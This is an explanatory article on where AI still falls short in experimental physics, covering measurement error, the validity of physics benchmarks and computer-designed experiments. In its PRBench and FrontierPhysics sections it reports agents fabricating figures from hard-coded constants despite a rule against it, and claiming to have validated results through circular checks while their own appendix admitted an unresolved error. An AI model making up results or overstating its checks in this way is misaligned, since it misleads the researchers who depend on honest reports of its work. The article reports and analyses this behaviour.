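# Where AI still falls short in physics: experimental design, measurement and messy empirical work

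## What a physics experiment involves

Experimental physicists learn about the world by building apparatus and taking readings with it, while theoretical physicists calculate what known or proposed laws imply. As of late 2026, the best AI systems can solve almost any well-posed physics calculation, but they are much worse at producing a new measurement that other physicists would trust. Knowing what an experiment consists of helps explain the difference, and a classroom exercise is enough to show this. In the exercise, students use the swing of a pendulum to find g, the acceleration of a falling object near the Earth's surface.

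### From a question to a result

A weight on a string of length L takes a time T, its period, to swing out and back. For small swings

T = 2π√(L/g), which rearranges to g = 4π²L/T².

In *Measurement of g*, a teaching-laboratory exercise from Bucknell University, students get a pendulum, a stopwatch, a metre stick and calipers. They must measure g, the acceleration due to gravity, and estimate the uncertainty in their result.

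The first step is to choose a specific question. "Measure g" is not quite specific enough, because gravity varies from place to place and weakens with height, so the experimenter has to decide where to measure it and how accurately. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard reference from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), gives the example of a steel bar one metre long. Measuring its length to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and air pressure, which is unnecessary if a millimetre is accurate enough.

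The next step is designing the apparatus, which mostly means estimating the errors in advance. Suppose stopwatch timing by hand is off by about 0.1 seconds. Over a single two-second swing, that is a 5% error in the period T and a 10% error in g, because g depends on the square of the period. Timing ten swings together spreads the same 0.1 seconds over twenty seconds and reduces the error in g to 1%. Longer runs help further, but only up to a point. A pendulum loses height as it swings, so a long run needs a wide start, and wide swings take longer than the formula predicts, a trade-off that comes up in *Determination of Acceleration due to Gravity, g, with Simple Pendulum*. At an amplitude of 20 degrees, the period is about 0.8% too long, which lowers the measured g by 1.5%.

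Physicists usually do this kind of planning with a simulator, a computer model that predicts what an experiment would show. The pendulum formula is about as simple as a simulator can be, and even it has a simulation gap, a difference between its predictions and what the real apparatus does.

Then someone has to build the apparatus. Knots slip, string stretches under load, and a clamp that looks rigid sways with the weight. An experienced person hangs the weight overnight before measuring the string, but may never have written that down or thought of it as knowledge. This kind of skill is called tacit knowledge.

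Calibration means finding the settings and corrections that make an instrument's readings accurate. JCGM splits it into two stages, first comparing the instrument with standards of known value and then using that comparison to convert later readings into results. Here the experimenter would check the stopwatch against a time signal for a day and the metre stick against a certified length. A watch that gains ten seconds a day shifts g by about 0.02%, which hardly matters at this level. But a stick that has lost 3 mm from its zero end makes every one-metre string read 3 mm too long, so g comes out 0.3% too high each time.

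Taking readings involves judgement. The instructions in Lafayette College's *The Simple Pendulum*, where a light beam times the swings, give likely causes for odd readings. A couple of stray points probably mean somebody walked past. A period that suddenly doubles probably means the swing has become too small for the weight to clear the beam. The numbers alone are not enough to decide which points to delete, so it helps to have watched the experiment.

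Analysis turns the readings into a value and an uncertainty. A physicist blogging at the University of Waikato recommends timing the pendulum at several lengths and plotting T² against L, rather than simply putting the average period into the formula. If every length is wrong by the same amount δ, then T² = (4π²/g)(L + δ). This is a straight line whose slope, 4π²/g, does not depend on δ, so the error from the worn metre stick does not affect the value of g. Estimating the uncertainty is harder to reduce to a recipe. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the legal-metrology edition of JCGM's introduction to the subject, describes the job as "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one", since it depends on detailed knowledge of the particular measurement.

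The last step is to rule out other explanations. If the experiment gives 9.66 m/s² instead of the textbook 9.81, the cause could be wide swings, a slipping knot, a swaying clamp or, very improbably, a local anomaly in gravity. The experimenter changes one thing at a time, halving the swing to see whether the measured g changes, then replacing the string, then handing the stopwatch to somebody else. Physicists at the University of Maryland worked through the corrections systematically in *Pendulum*, an article in the *American Journal of Physics*, and measured g to four significant figures with a simple laboratory set-up. In practice, a suspicion that arises at this stage often sends people back to the design.

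### Scatter and bias

Statistical error is random scatter between readings. The thumb is early on one run and late on the next, so averaging many runs shrinks the effect. Systematic error is a bias that all the readings share, like the one from the worn stick, so averaging doesn't reduce it. JCGM's slightly wider definition of systematic error also includes errors that vary predictably.

The arithmetic is short. Lab notes from Michigan State University derive the first half of it: if single readings scatter by σ, the sum of n independent readings scatters by σ√n, and dividing by n to get the mean leaves σ/√n. A shared bias b passes through the same averaging unchanged, because n copies of b divided by n is still b. Squared uncertainties add, so the total uncertainty u obeys

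u² = σ²/n + b².

In the pendulum experiment, timing ten swings gave a scatter of about 1% in g, or 0.1 m/s², and the worn stick gave a bias of about 0.03 m/s². In units of 0.1 m/s², the scatter is σ = 1 and the bias is b = 0.3.

| Readings n | Scatter of the mean, σ/√n | Bias b | Total u | Swinging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.04 | 20 seconds |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 33 minutes |
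| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.3 days |

The first half hour of readings cuts the uncertainty to less than a third, and the next two days barely reduce it further. Bias overtakes scatter after only about eleven readings, and from then on the experimenter gains more by finding a better ruler. Halving b brings u down to 0.18 at a hundred readings, which is lower than any number of extra swings with the old ruler could achieve.

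All this assumes that the experimenter knows about b. JCGM's guide states that an unrecognised systematic effect contributes to a result's error but cannot be included in its stated uncertainty. A student who takes ten thousand readings and never suspects that the stick is inaccurate will report an uncertainty of 0.01 for a result that is off by 0.3.

In 1906 Friedrich Kühnen and Philipp Furtwängler published an absolute value of g, measured with pendulums at Potsdam, of 981,274 ± 3 milligals (a milligal is a hundred-thousandth of a metre per second squared). They had repeated the measurement in long series with different pendulums and bearings, according to GFZ, the geoscience research centre in Potsdam. Their value became the reference for gravity measurements worldwide. From the 1930s other measurements kept coming out lower, and the Potsdam figure turned out to be about 14 milligals too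 high, nearly five times its stated uncertainty. It remained the official reference until 1971. According to *Gravity in Potsdam and a dignified Christmas tree ball*, nobody has fully explained the discrepancy.

### Signal, noise and drift

Signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the effect being measured compared with the random fluctuations in the readings. It is high when a pendulum is used to measure g itself, but much lower when the aim is to test whether gravity is weaker on the tenth floor than on the ground. Thirty metres of height lowers g by roughly 0.0001 m/s², while single readings scatter by 0.1 m/s², so the ratio is about one in a thousand. Averaging n readings raises the ratio by a factor of √n. Reaching even a ratio of one would therefore take about a million readings, or more than seven months of uninterrupted swinging.

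Averaging is still the standard way to reduce noise when readings are quick. Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Case Study*, describe it for superconducting qubits, tiny circuits used as the basic units of some quantum computers. To find the frequency at which a circuit on the chip resonates, the electronics send in a pulse and digitise the returning voltage, repeat this many times, average the results, and then move to the next frequency.

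Drift is slow change in an apparatus that makes earlier calibrations wrong. A pendulum's string keeps stretching, for example. In electronics, NIST's *Drift*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, lists heat building up in the instrument as the frequent cause over short periods. Drift invalidates the σ²/n term, which assumes independent readings, because readings taken a minute apart on a warming instrument tend to be wrong in the same direction. JCGM's guide calls for other statistical methods when readings are correlated in time. Experimenters can sometimes remove drift by ordering the readings carefully. If they measure a reference, then the sample twice, then the reference again, a steady drift adds the same amount to both averages and cancels in the difference. An unsteady drift does not cancel, so they have to recalibrate, which takes time in which the apparatus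 can drift further.

### Two kinds of AI

The AI systems that physicists use in experiments fall into two groups. The first group, specialised models, learn from one kind of data to do one job. A model for a pendulum experiment might learn from thousands of video clips to report the period, and it could easily be faster and more consistent than a person with a stopwatch. But it would have learned nothing about how string behaves. If the camera or lighting changes, its answers may go wrong without warning because the new data differ from the data it learned from. This problem is called distribution shift.

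An agent is a language model (an AI system trained on very large amounts of text) connected to tools such as code or instruments. It acts, checks the result and decides what to do next. Given the instruction "find g", an agent could read the timer's manual, write the control code, fit the line of T² against L and draft the report, and it might include the amplitude correction without prompting. But it would need a person or a robot to tie the pendulum's knot. This need matters less in some fields. Yankelevich and colleagues point out that once a qubit chip is cold, software controls almost the whole experiment.

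*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the AI systems that have so far controlled experiments in a closed loop, in fields from chemistry to plasma physics, are task-specific controllers rather than general agents. An agent can also use a specialised model as one of its tools. But the two kinds of system have such different strengths and failures that we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

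### What a benchmark score shows

Much of the evidence about AI systems, and agents in particular, comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A score directly shows how often a system succeeded on those tasks, under that rule, with the tools it had. Most readers want to infer something broader, and researchers encourage this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the field mostly reports scores as if they were the ability itself.

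A benchmark is a measurement, so the formula above applies to it. Adding questions reduces the scatter. On a hundred pass-or-fail questions, a system that gets half of them right has a statistical uncertainty of about five percentage points, so a three-point lead over another system is weak evidence that it is better. If the questions measure something other than what the benchmark's title describes, the result is biased, and adding questions of the same kind will not reduce that bias.

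For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In one of their examples, the questions come from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict performance on numbers that make it harder. The review stops at 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks for agents, some of which are much more realistic.

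Benchmark labels are also less informative than they look. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Among capability benchmarks, rankings on two tests of the same ability often agreed no more closely than rankings on tests of supposedly different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. Rankings sometimes agreed more closely between tests with the same format, such as multiple choice, than between tests of the same subject. All the tasks were single questions with single answers, so the finding may not apply to agents working on long tasks. Still, a high score on a test labeled "experimental reasoning" could easily reflect general ability and familiarity with the format.

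Another difficulty with laboratory benchmarks is that nobody can ship the same live apparatus to every AI developer. Cai and colleagues got around this by recording data from real condensed-matter experiments and building virtual instruments that play the data back when an agent requests a reading. The agent has to plan and run the measurement much as it would in a laboratory. But the virtual instruments leave out drift and hysteresis (the dependence of a reading on what the apparatus did earlier), and the benchmark does not count the time an action would take. Scores on replayed data therefore probably overstate an agent's ability somewhat, at least where those effects are strong.

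### Why an experiment is unlike a calculation

Calculations are close to ideal practice for an AI system. It can check an answer by putting it back into the equation, redoing the derivation by another route or running the code again, all in seconds and at almost no cost. A failed attempt does not affect the next one. Developers can run millions of attempts and train the system on the ones that succeeded.

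A single qubit measurement takes from a few seconds to tens of minutes, and measurements on the same chip run one after another. Yankelevich and colleagues conclude that swarms of agents cannot speed this up by trying everything in parallel, because the apparatus is the bottleneck. Calibrating a novel multi-qubit chip can take months and thousands of measurements before the main experiment begins.

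Cai and colleagues also describe the laboratory as a harder setting than software because instruments keep their state from one run to the next, their responses drift and carry noise, and a wrong command can damage the sample or the hardware. For example, a magnet that an agent has driven to a high field does not reset when the agent starts over. For work on live equipment, they built a dialog box where the experimenter has to approve an agent's commands before the instruments receive them. This is a sensible precaution, but it slows the work.

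Experimental feedback is also ambiguous. If a calculation fails its check, the mistake is somewhere in the calculation, but if the pendulum gives 9.66 m/s² for g, the fault may lie in the string, the clamp, the stopwatch, the analysis or the assumption that the swing was small, and the number alone doesn't show which. The student can at least compare the result with the textbook value, whereas a new measurement is usually made because there is no known value to compare it with.

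AI systems also cannot easily learn from other people's failed experiments. Yankelevich and colleagues note that published papers contain only a tiny fraction of an experiment's data, mostly the final successful results. They suspect that agents may need extra training to acquire what experimenters call intuition. Simulators offer inexpensive practice and partly make up for the missing data, but they teach an agent only the physics that someone has included. For example, a simulated pendulum's string does not stretch unless someone programmed it to.

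## Calculation is largely solved, open-ended research is not

Physicists who went through CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, and similar benchmarks question by question traced most of the language models' supposed mistakes to the questions or the marking. Published leaderboards, by contrast, suggest that models get most hard physics problems wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads CritPt with a score of only 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models.

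### Marking the exam again

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team based mainly at Yale, checked six widely used benchmarks. Three of them (UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics) draw on exercises that were already public. Experts wrote the questions for the other three: CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on condensed-matter theory) and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics). The team used only text questions with a definite final answer. Faculty and graduate researchers then reviewed questions in their own subfields and attributed each apparent error to the model, the grader or the benchmark.

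A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question. A grader error is a correct answer that the marking software marks wrong. One PHYBench problem was to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the official answer of √6P/18, but the software gave it zero marks. A benchmark error is a defect in the question or its official answer. One CritPt problem was to find the lowest energy of a model magnet, but it didn't specify the convention for the spins, and the two usual conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

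Of the 308 apparent errors that the reviewers classified, 194 were benchmark errors, 95 were grader errors and only 19 were model errors. The team then repaired or dropped the faulty questions and scored the models again. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the three expert-written benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
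| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The scores before and after come from different sets of questions, and I would not trust the three rises equally.

CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison. The reviewers dropped one question, repaired 29 and kept the same marking procedure throughout.

On HLE-Physics, the score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116, but the number of right answers fell from about 96 to about 91. The whole rise comes from removing 86 questions, so it depends on whether the reviewers judged those questions correctly. The reviewers also looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they could not catch a wrong answer that the benchmark had marked as right.

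CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers derived their own, and they had the expertise to cover only 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 as originally worded. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice the published score. The published score therefore looks far too low, if the reviewers' answers are right. CritPt's developers have since released a revised version, CritPt v2.

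The repaired questions still separate strong models from weaker ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 54.6% on the corrected CritPt.

Ansari and colleagues also examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing after the corrections. On one, it worked out three numbers correctly in all four attempts but then added their reciprocals, although the question asked for the sum of the numbers. Another asked about a projectile that explodes in flight. The model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed, but the rule holds only for positions at the same instant, and fragments can land at different times. The physics was familiar in both cases, but the model failed to check what the first question asked for and whether the rule applied in the second.

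### Fifty unpublished problems

A model may have memorised the answers to public questions, so *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 problems that experts in many areas of theoretical physics had solved but never published. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less without AI, but a specialist in a neighbouring area would need much longer.

One problem concerns the Page time, a moment in a black hole's life that matters for how information escapes. To solve it, a physicist has to find a paper with a similar calculation in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and write a program that solves them without failing at the end points, where the equations become singular. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

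GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 49 of the 50 problems with no human hints, for an average of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without internet access, both solved 46, so they seem to have memorised much of the specialist literature. Cheaper models did much worse. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21.

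Astra's score was lower at first. The organisers gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and its response attributed the mistakes to the humans. The contributors checked their own work and corrected the subtle errors they found, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

In the one problem that no model solved, the agent gets a curve and has to find a differential equation that would produce it. The intended solution depends on a loose reading of the question. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers do have to work out what physics produced slightly imprecise data. That is close to an experimenter's daily work, but a single trick question is weak evidence that models are bad at it.

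The test has other limits. Each agent ran only once, so a gap of three problems between two agents may be luck. Some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked. The organisers describe the collection as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. Even so, I think a result of 49 out of 50 makes it hard to argue that concrete calculation is still a weakness.

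Physicists' own accounts mostly agree. Suvrat Raju, who helped organise TheoPhysEval, said in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) that there would be no second version because people had already contributed the hardest problems they could. Juan Maldacena, a prominent theorist, uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. Another physicist posted that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken ten hours to recreate the core of his PhD thesis, which had originally taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

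Andreas Karch at the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty TheoPhysEval solutions, now sends Astra one of his old papers a day and says it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him a free high-tier subscription. These are anecdotes from people who chose to use the tools heavily, but they fit the test results.

### Reproducing a published calculation

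*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, March 2026) tested agents on longer work, using 30 published physics papers from 11 subfields. For each paper, an agent had to understand the method, write the code from scratch and reproduce the numbers.

The team chose papers whose main results come from numerical modelling or simulation, not experiments, although some commentary, including the online post *ai is bad at physics*, has called them experimental. No agent handled an instrument or analysed new measurements, so the scores are at most indirect evidence about experimental work.

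The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34%. It scored 78% for understanding the methods, 43% for the correctness of its code and 21% for matching the papers' numbers, which carried the most weight. No agent fully reproduced any paper, which required scoring above 90% on every part of the marking scheme.

Many of the errors were small and produced no error message. In one task the agent left a factor of i out of one term, and the program filled the whole output with "not a number". In another it skipped a reordering step, which moved a simulated laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds, outside its intended window. The code still ran to the end, and the agents rarely worked backwards from a strange result to its cause.

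Sometimes the agents made up results. One agent built what looked like a complete simulation of interacting quantum particles, but the scripts that produced its figures didn't use the simulation and instead drew exponential curves from hard-coded constants. Some of the values were wrong by orders of magnitude. The instructions had forbidden making up results, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents lose track of such rules over a long task.

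GPT-5.3-Codex is several releases old, so current agents would almost certainly score higher. I doubt the silent errors have gone away, though, because a newer, harder test showed much the same problem.

### Whole research projects

Unlike PRBench, *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) does not give agents the paper each task is based on. For this benchmark, 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The original projects took about 270 days on average. The agent gets roughly what a research supervisor would say at the start of a project, plus any data files it needs. It has to read the literature, choose a method, do the work, check it, and submit both numerical results and a manuscript.

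An attempt passes only if every number is within tolerance and it meets every requirement that the task's author considers essential to the science. An AI reviewer checks the manuscript and the agent's working against these requirements.

The team tested 22 models in 26 configurations, with three attempts at each task, or 168 attempts per configuration. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and passed 46 (27.4%). GPT-6 Astra passed 39 (23.2%). Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right in 77 attempts, but 31 of those still failed on other parts of the research.

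Scores are rising fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, run in the same software, passed only 7.1%. The comparison does not include Claude Fable 5.2, which currently leads on CritPt.

The Yale audit raises the worry that this benchmark is broken too. To check, task authors and a group of physicists read all 168 attempts from one configuration of GPT-6 Astra and found nine that the graders had wrongly failed. Correcting them raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%, a much smaller change than the jumps on CritPt. The graders also marked the task authors' own papers, which scored 96.2% on average, although on three tasks the author's manuscript failed an "essential" requirement.

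A bigger gap in the evidence is that You and colleagues report no results for physicists working under the same ten-hour limit. I expect many would also fail. The benchmark shows that agents rarely finish this kind of project to a publishable standard, but not that they do worse than a physicist would in ten hours.

### Theory against experiment

FrontierPhysics covers theoretical, computational and experimental physics but does not give separate scores for each. It sorts its tasks into nine domains of four to twelve tasks each, and warns that differences between domains are uncertain because the domains are so small.

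The expert review of Astra's attempts gives a rough idea of how its results varied by field. Astra passed four of the six astrophysics tasks at least once. In atomic, molecular and optical physics, where the tasks involve things like ion traps and laser-controlled atoms, it passed one of seven, or three if we count attempts that the graders wrongly failed.

The results don't divide into success on theory and failure on experiment. All three attempts passed a task on turbulence in the solar wind. On a task about searching for sources of cosmic neutrinos, all three built the search correctly, but two failed over details such as saving a file in a forbidden place. All three failed a purely theoretical problem about the boundary of a model magnet because they set up one boundary condition wrong.

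The weak spot seems to be tasks that depend on how hardware behaves. In a task on melting metal powder with a laser, Astra recommended settings that give unstable results and labelled some of them stable. In a soldering task, its risk scores barely changed even when the amount of solder paste was clearly dangerous. In a comparison of ion traps, it solved the electrostatics correctly but did not connect trap depth to ion loss in a real experiment. An experienced engineer would probably notice these problems at once.

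All of these tasks ran on computers. Even the experimental ones used data files or simulated devices, so the agents never had to deal with physical faults such as a loose cable.

### How the attempts failed

The reviewers labelled each of the 143 failed attempts with one or more causes. Lack of rigour came up in 48%, missing physical intuition in 34%, poor use of the literature in 27%, and failure to follow instructions in 26%. Plain physics mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a misunderstood concept, were less common.

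A typical lapse in rigour was the circular check, in which an agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, then reported success. In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, the agents kept an incorrect sign and adjusted other parameters to compensate. They claimed to have validated the result, although their own appendix described the unresolved problem.

One cosmology task was to measure the scale of a faint regularity in the spacing of galaxies, which astronomers use as a ruler. Astra's software reported a precise scale every time, even for data that contained no such regularity. This looks to me like the most worrying failure in the set, because a program that always finds a signal can't show whether the signal is real and may mislead researchers.

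Missing intuition usually meant failing to see which effect mattered. In one attempt to simulate quantum physics with highly excited atoms, the agent left the decay of those atoms out of its list of error sources. The reviewers think any atomic physicist would have included it. The model almost certainly had the knowledge, but nothing in the task prompted it to use it.

### One failed project

One task, whose full instructions are published, shows how these problems combine. A laser can push strontium atoms in a row into a Rydberg state, a highly excited state in which an atom tends to stop its neighbours from entering the same state. As experimenters change the laser's detuning (its offset from the atoms' natural frequency), the row switches from a disordered state to an ordered one, in which every other atom is excited. The agent has to find the critical detuning, the point where a very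 long row would switch, using a simulated apparatus that holds at most three atoms.

A physicist would first calibrate the small apparatus and use it to measure how strongly the atoms interact. They would then model a longer row. The simplest model assumes that two neighbours are never excited together, but here the interaction is not much stronger than the laser's drive, so the model needs a correction. Finally, they would simulate rows of up to about 30 atoms and extrapolate the results to an infinite row.

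The extrapolation is easy to get wrong. Let σ be the strength of the alternating pattern in the middle of a row of L atoms. At the critical point, theory says that σ shrinks roughly as L^(−1/8). Multiplying σ by L^(1/8) should therefore cancel the effect of length, so that curves for different lengths cross at the critical detuning. But this ignores the ends of the row. With open ends, the right factor is

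sin(π/(L+2))^(−1/8).

From 7 atoms to 11, the simple factor grows by 5.8% and the correct one by 4.6%. That difference is enough to put the crossing in the wrong place.

Astra failed in all three attempts. It used more repetitions of the simulated experiment than a real laboratory could realistically run, skipped the calibration, mishandled the open ends and made weak use of the literature. The reviewers also criticised the task for rigid checks on the wording of section headings and an unclear assumption about neighbouring atoms, but did not think these flaws changed the outcome.

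I find the skipped calibration the most telling of these mistakes, because every later step relies on the apparatus's readings and the agent had no way to notice afterward that they were off.

### Who sets the problem and who can check it

The four tests leave the agent with different amounts to decide:

| Test | Settled in advance | Left to the agent | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt, corrected | The question and its conventions | The calculation | 87.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
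| TheoPhysEval | The question | Finding a method, then the calculation | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| PRBench | The question and most of the method | The code and any missing details | 34% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| FrontierPhysics | The aim and some of the data | The plan, method, checks and argument | 27% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The scores are not directly comparable because the models and marking rules differ, and a newer agent would probably score higher on PRBench. Still, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval but 23% on FrontierPhysics, and I don't think differences in marking alone can explain a gap that large.

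AI does better at calculation partly because someone else has already specified the problem. Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into one that has an answer. In their experience, agents asked to propose problems dwell on details that a physicist would find uninteresting, and are not good at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier, related one that is just as interesting. They call these impressions and have not measured them.

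John Sous, who worked on the Yale audit, makes a similar point in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026). His example is Robert Laughlin, who explained a strange state of electrons in 1983. No computer could do the calculation directly, so Laughlin guessed the form of the solution from its symmetry and limiting behaviour, and later won a Nobel Prize for the work. Sous also says that AI agents on a research project drift, make inconsistent choices and forget what they have already established.

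The other part is whether an agent can check its result independently. No agent in these tests saw the reference answers, but an agent can still redo a well-posed calculation by another route. In a research project, the check often depends on the same choices as the result, which is how circular checks arise. Hugging Face, whose *physics-intern* project aims to build an agent for theoretical physics, says the field is hard for autonomous agents because it lacks a reliable feedback signal. Mathematicians can get that signal from proof-checking software, which rejects a proof that contains a gap.

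Work on open problems seems to support this. Ansari and colleagues applied the kind of agent set-up that had succeeded on open mathematics conjectures to several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents made much less progress than they had in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

By December 2026, OpenAI had announced that its AI had solved half of the Yang–Mills existence problem, a famous question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an overview on a Chinese news site. Anthropic had announced that Claude had solved an open problem about black holes, according to the same overview. Critics called the Yang–Mills result oversold. Both are the kind of mathematical problem that suits AI, and a proof checker or an independent recalculation could confirm the answers.

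The same overview describes quantum gravity, the search for a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, as the opposite case. An AI system can produce self-consistent theories there, but nobody can tell which is right because the machines needed to observe the effects are far beyond present technology.

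## Designing an apparatus

Computers are good at the part of experimental design that physicists can turn into a calculation. If physicists can list the available components, predict what any arrangement of them would do and score the result, a program can try far more arrangements than a person could. *Nature* published a review of this approach on 2 September 2026. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, AI can now propose experiments in various areas of physics that would give more precise results than human designs. Adrien (2026), in *L’IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues*, a French news summary of the review, lists quantum optics, particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors, and adds that laboratories have built some of the designs. The best-known designs for large machines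 exist only in simulation.

### How the search works

Engineers have long used computers to tune the settings of a fixed apparatus. Newer programs also choose the components and how to connect them, which Adrien notes makes the number of possible arrangements immense. Many of the methods come from physicist Mario Krenn's group at the University of Tübingen.

Gravitational-wave detectors show how the method works. Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. LIGO, the US observatory that first detected one in 2015, sends laser beams down two arms four kilometres long and compares them when they return. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

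The program first needs a description of the components. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid with beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) at the crossings, mirrors between them and lasers around the edge. A mirror that reflects nothing is equivalent to no mirror, so the program can add or remove one by changing its reflectivity. It can therefore search for a layout by adjusting continuous numbers, which is much easier to automate than choosing between separate layouts. A grid of three by three beam splitters has 169 adjustable numbers, and some settings reproduce a simplified version of LIGO.

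Next, the simulator Finesse predicts what each setting would do. The LIGO community wrote Finesse, and most detector designers use it. It calculates S(f), the smallest stretching of space the detector could pick up at each wave frequency f, and the light power on each component.

Then the program combines these predictions into one score, which it tries to make as low as possible:

L = (1/N) Σ log S(fᵢ) + penalties

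The sum runs over N = 101 frequencies between 1 Hz and 10 kHz. Because of the logarithm, halving S counts equally at every frequency. The penalties keep the design within the limits of real hardware, such as 10 milliwatts of light on the final detector. For a component under light power x, with limit x₀ (both as logarithms), the penalty is

(10 + (x − x₀)) · σ(1000(x − x₀))

where σ switches from 0 to 1 as its argument passes zero. Below the limit the penalty is almost nothing, and just above it the penalty jumps to about 10. Making the detector twice as sensitive at every frequency lowers L by only 0.7, if the logarithms are natural ones, so a design that overloads a mirror has no chance of winning.

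The search usually follows gradients. The program works out how the score would change if each number moved slightly, moves all the numbers in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. Small random changes help it escape mediocre solutions. The search takes a lot of computing. With Finesse alone, a search on the three-by-three grid made 25.6 million simulator calls and ran for 32 hours to reach a set target. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Finesse, used the network to guide the search, and checked the resulting designs with Finesse. Reaching the same target then took about three and a half hours. Finesse computes the final figures, so they contain any errors in Finesse but not the network's errors.

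The last step is to simplify the highest-scoring design. A person or the program removes a component, retunes the rest and checks whether the score drops. Physicists then study what remains to try to work out why it performs well.

### What happened when somebody built one

The University of Vienna traces the method to Krenn's time there as a student. His group could not find a set-up that would show the quantum effects they wanted, so he described the laboratory's components mathematically, spent a few hours writing a program and left it running overnight. By morning it had produced a solution.

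Krenn called the program MELVIN. Scientific American describes a later run in which he gave it two crystals, each of which produced a pair of photons (particles of light) entangled in three dimensions. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, and the number of dimensions is roughly how many distinct values their properties can share. Krenn expected at most nine dimensions from combining the pairs, but MELVIN found a set-up with many more. He eventually worked out that the set-up relied on a technique that two groups of physicists had devised in the early 1990s.

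MELVIN's successor, PyTheus, represents an experiment as a network. Each point is a path a photon can take, and each line is a source that can send a pair of photons down two paths. The program starts with a very general network and adjusts it until the predicted quantum state matches the target. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to look for a better way of doing entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never met. In the standard method, from 1993, each of the two photons starts out entangled with a partner, and measuring the partners together entangles the original two. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that PyTheus produced a simpler arrangement using an idea from a separate field, the interference of many photons. Krenn was convinced it was wrong, but a mathematical analysis showed it was right. In December 2024,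 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment, and it worked as intended.

This is strong evidence that a computer can find a new experiment that works, but the case was favourable because the apparatus fits on a table, uses standard components and follows physics that simulators describe very well.

The gravitational-wave designs are more ambitious. Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology, who led LIGO's optimisation team in the mid-2000s, worked with Krenn's software, and *Physical Review X* published the results in 2025. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* describes proposals covering frequencies from 10 to 5,000 Hz. At first the program could use thousands of components spread over hundreds of kilometres, and Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the outputs "looked like alien things". His team then found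 ways to clean them up, and one design had an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulates between the main instrument and the detector.

The team took months to understand the ring. They think it probably relies on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that the ring would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start. A gravitational wave's amplitude is inversely proportional to the distance it has travelled, so a detector that is 10 to 15% more sensitive across the relevant frequencies can detect events 10 to 15% farther away. This increases the volume of space it covers, and the number of nearby events it detects, by 33 to 52%.

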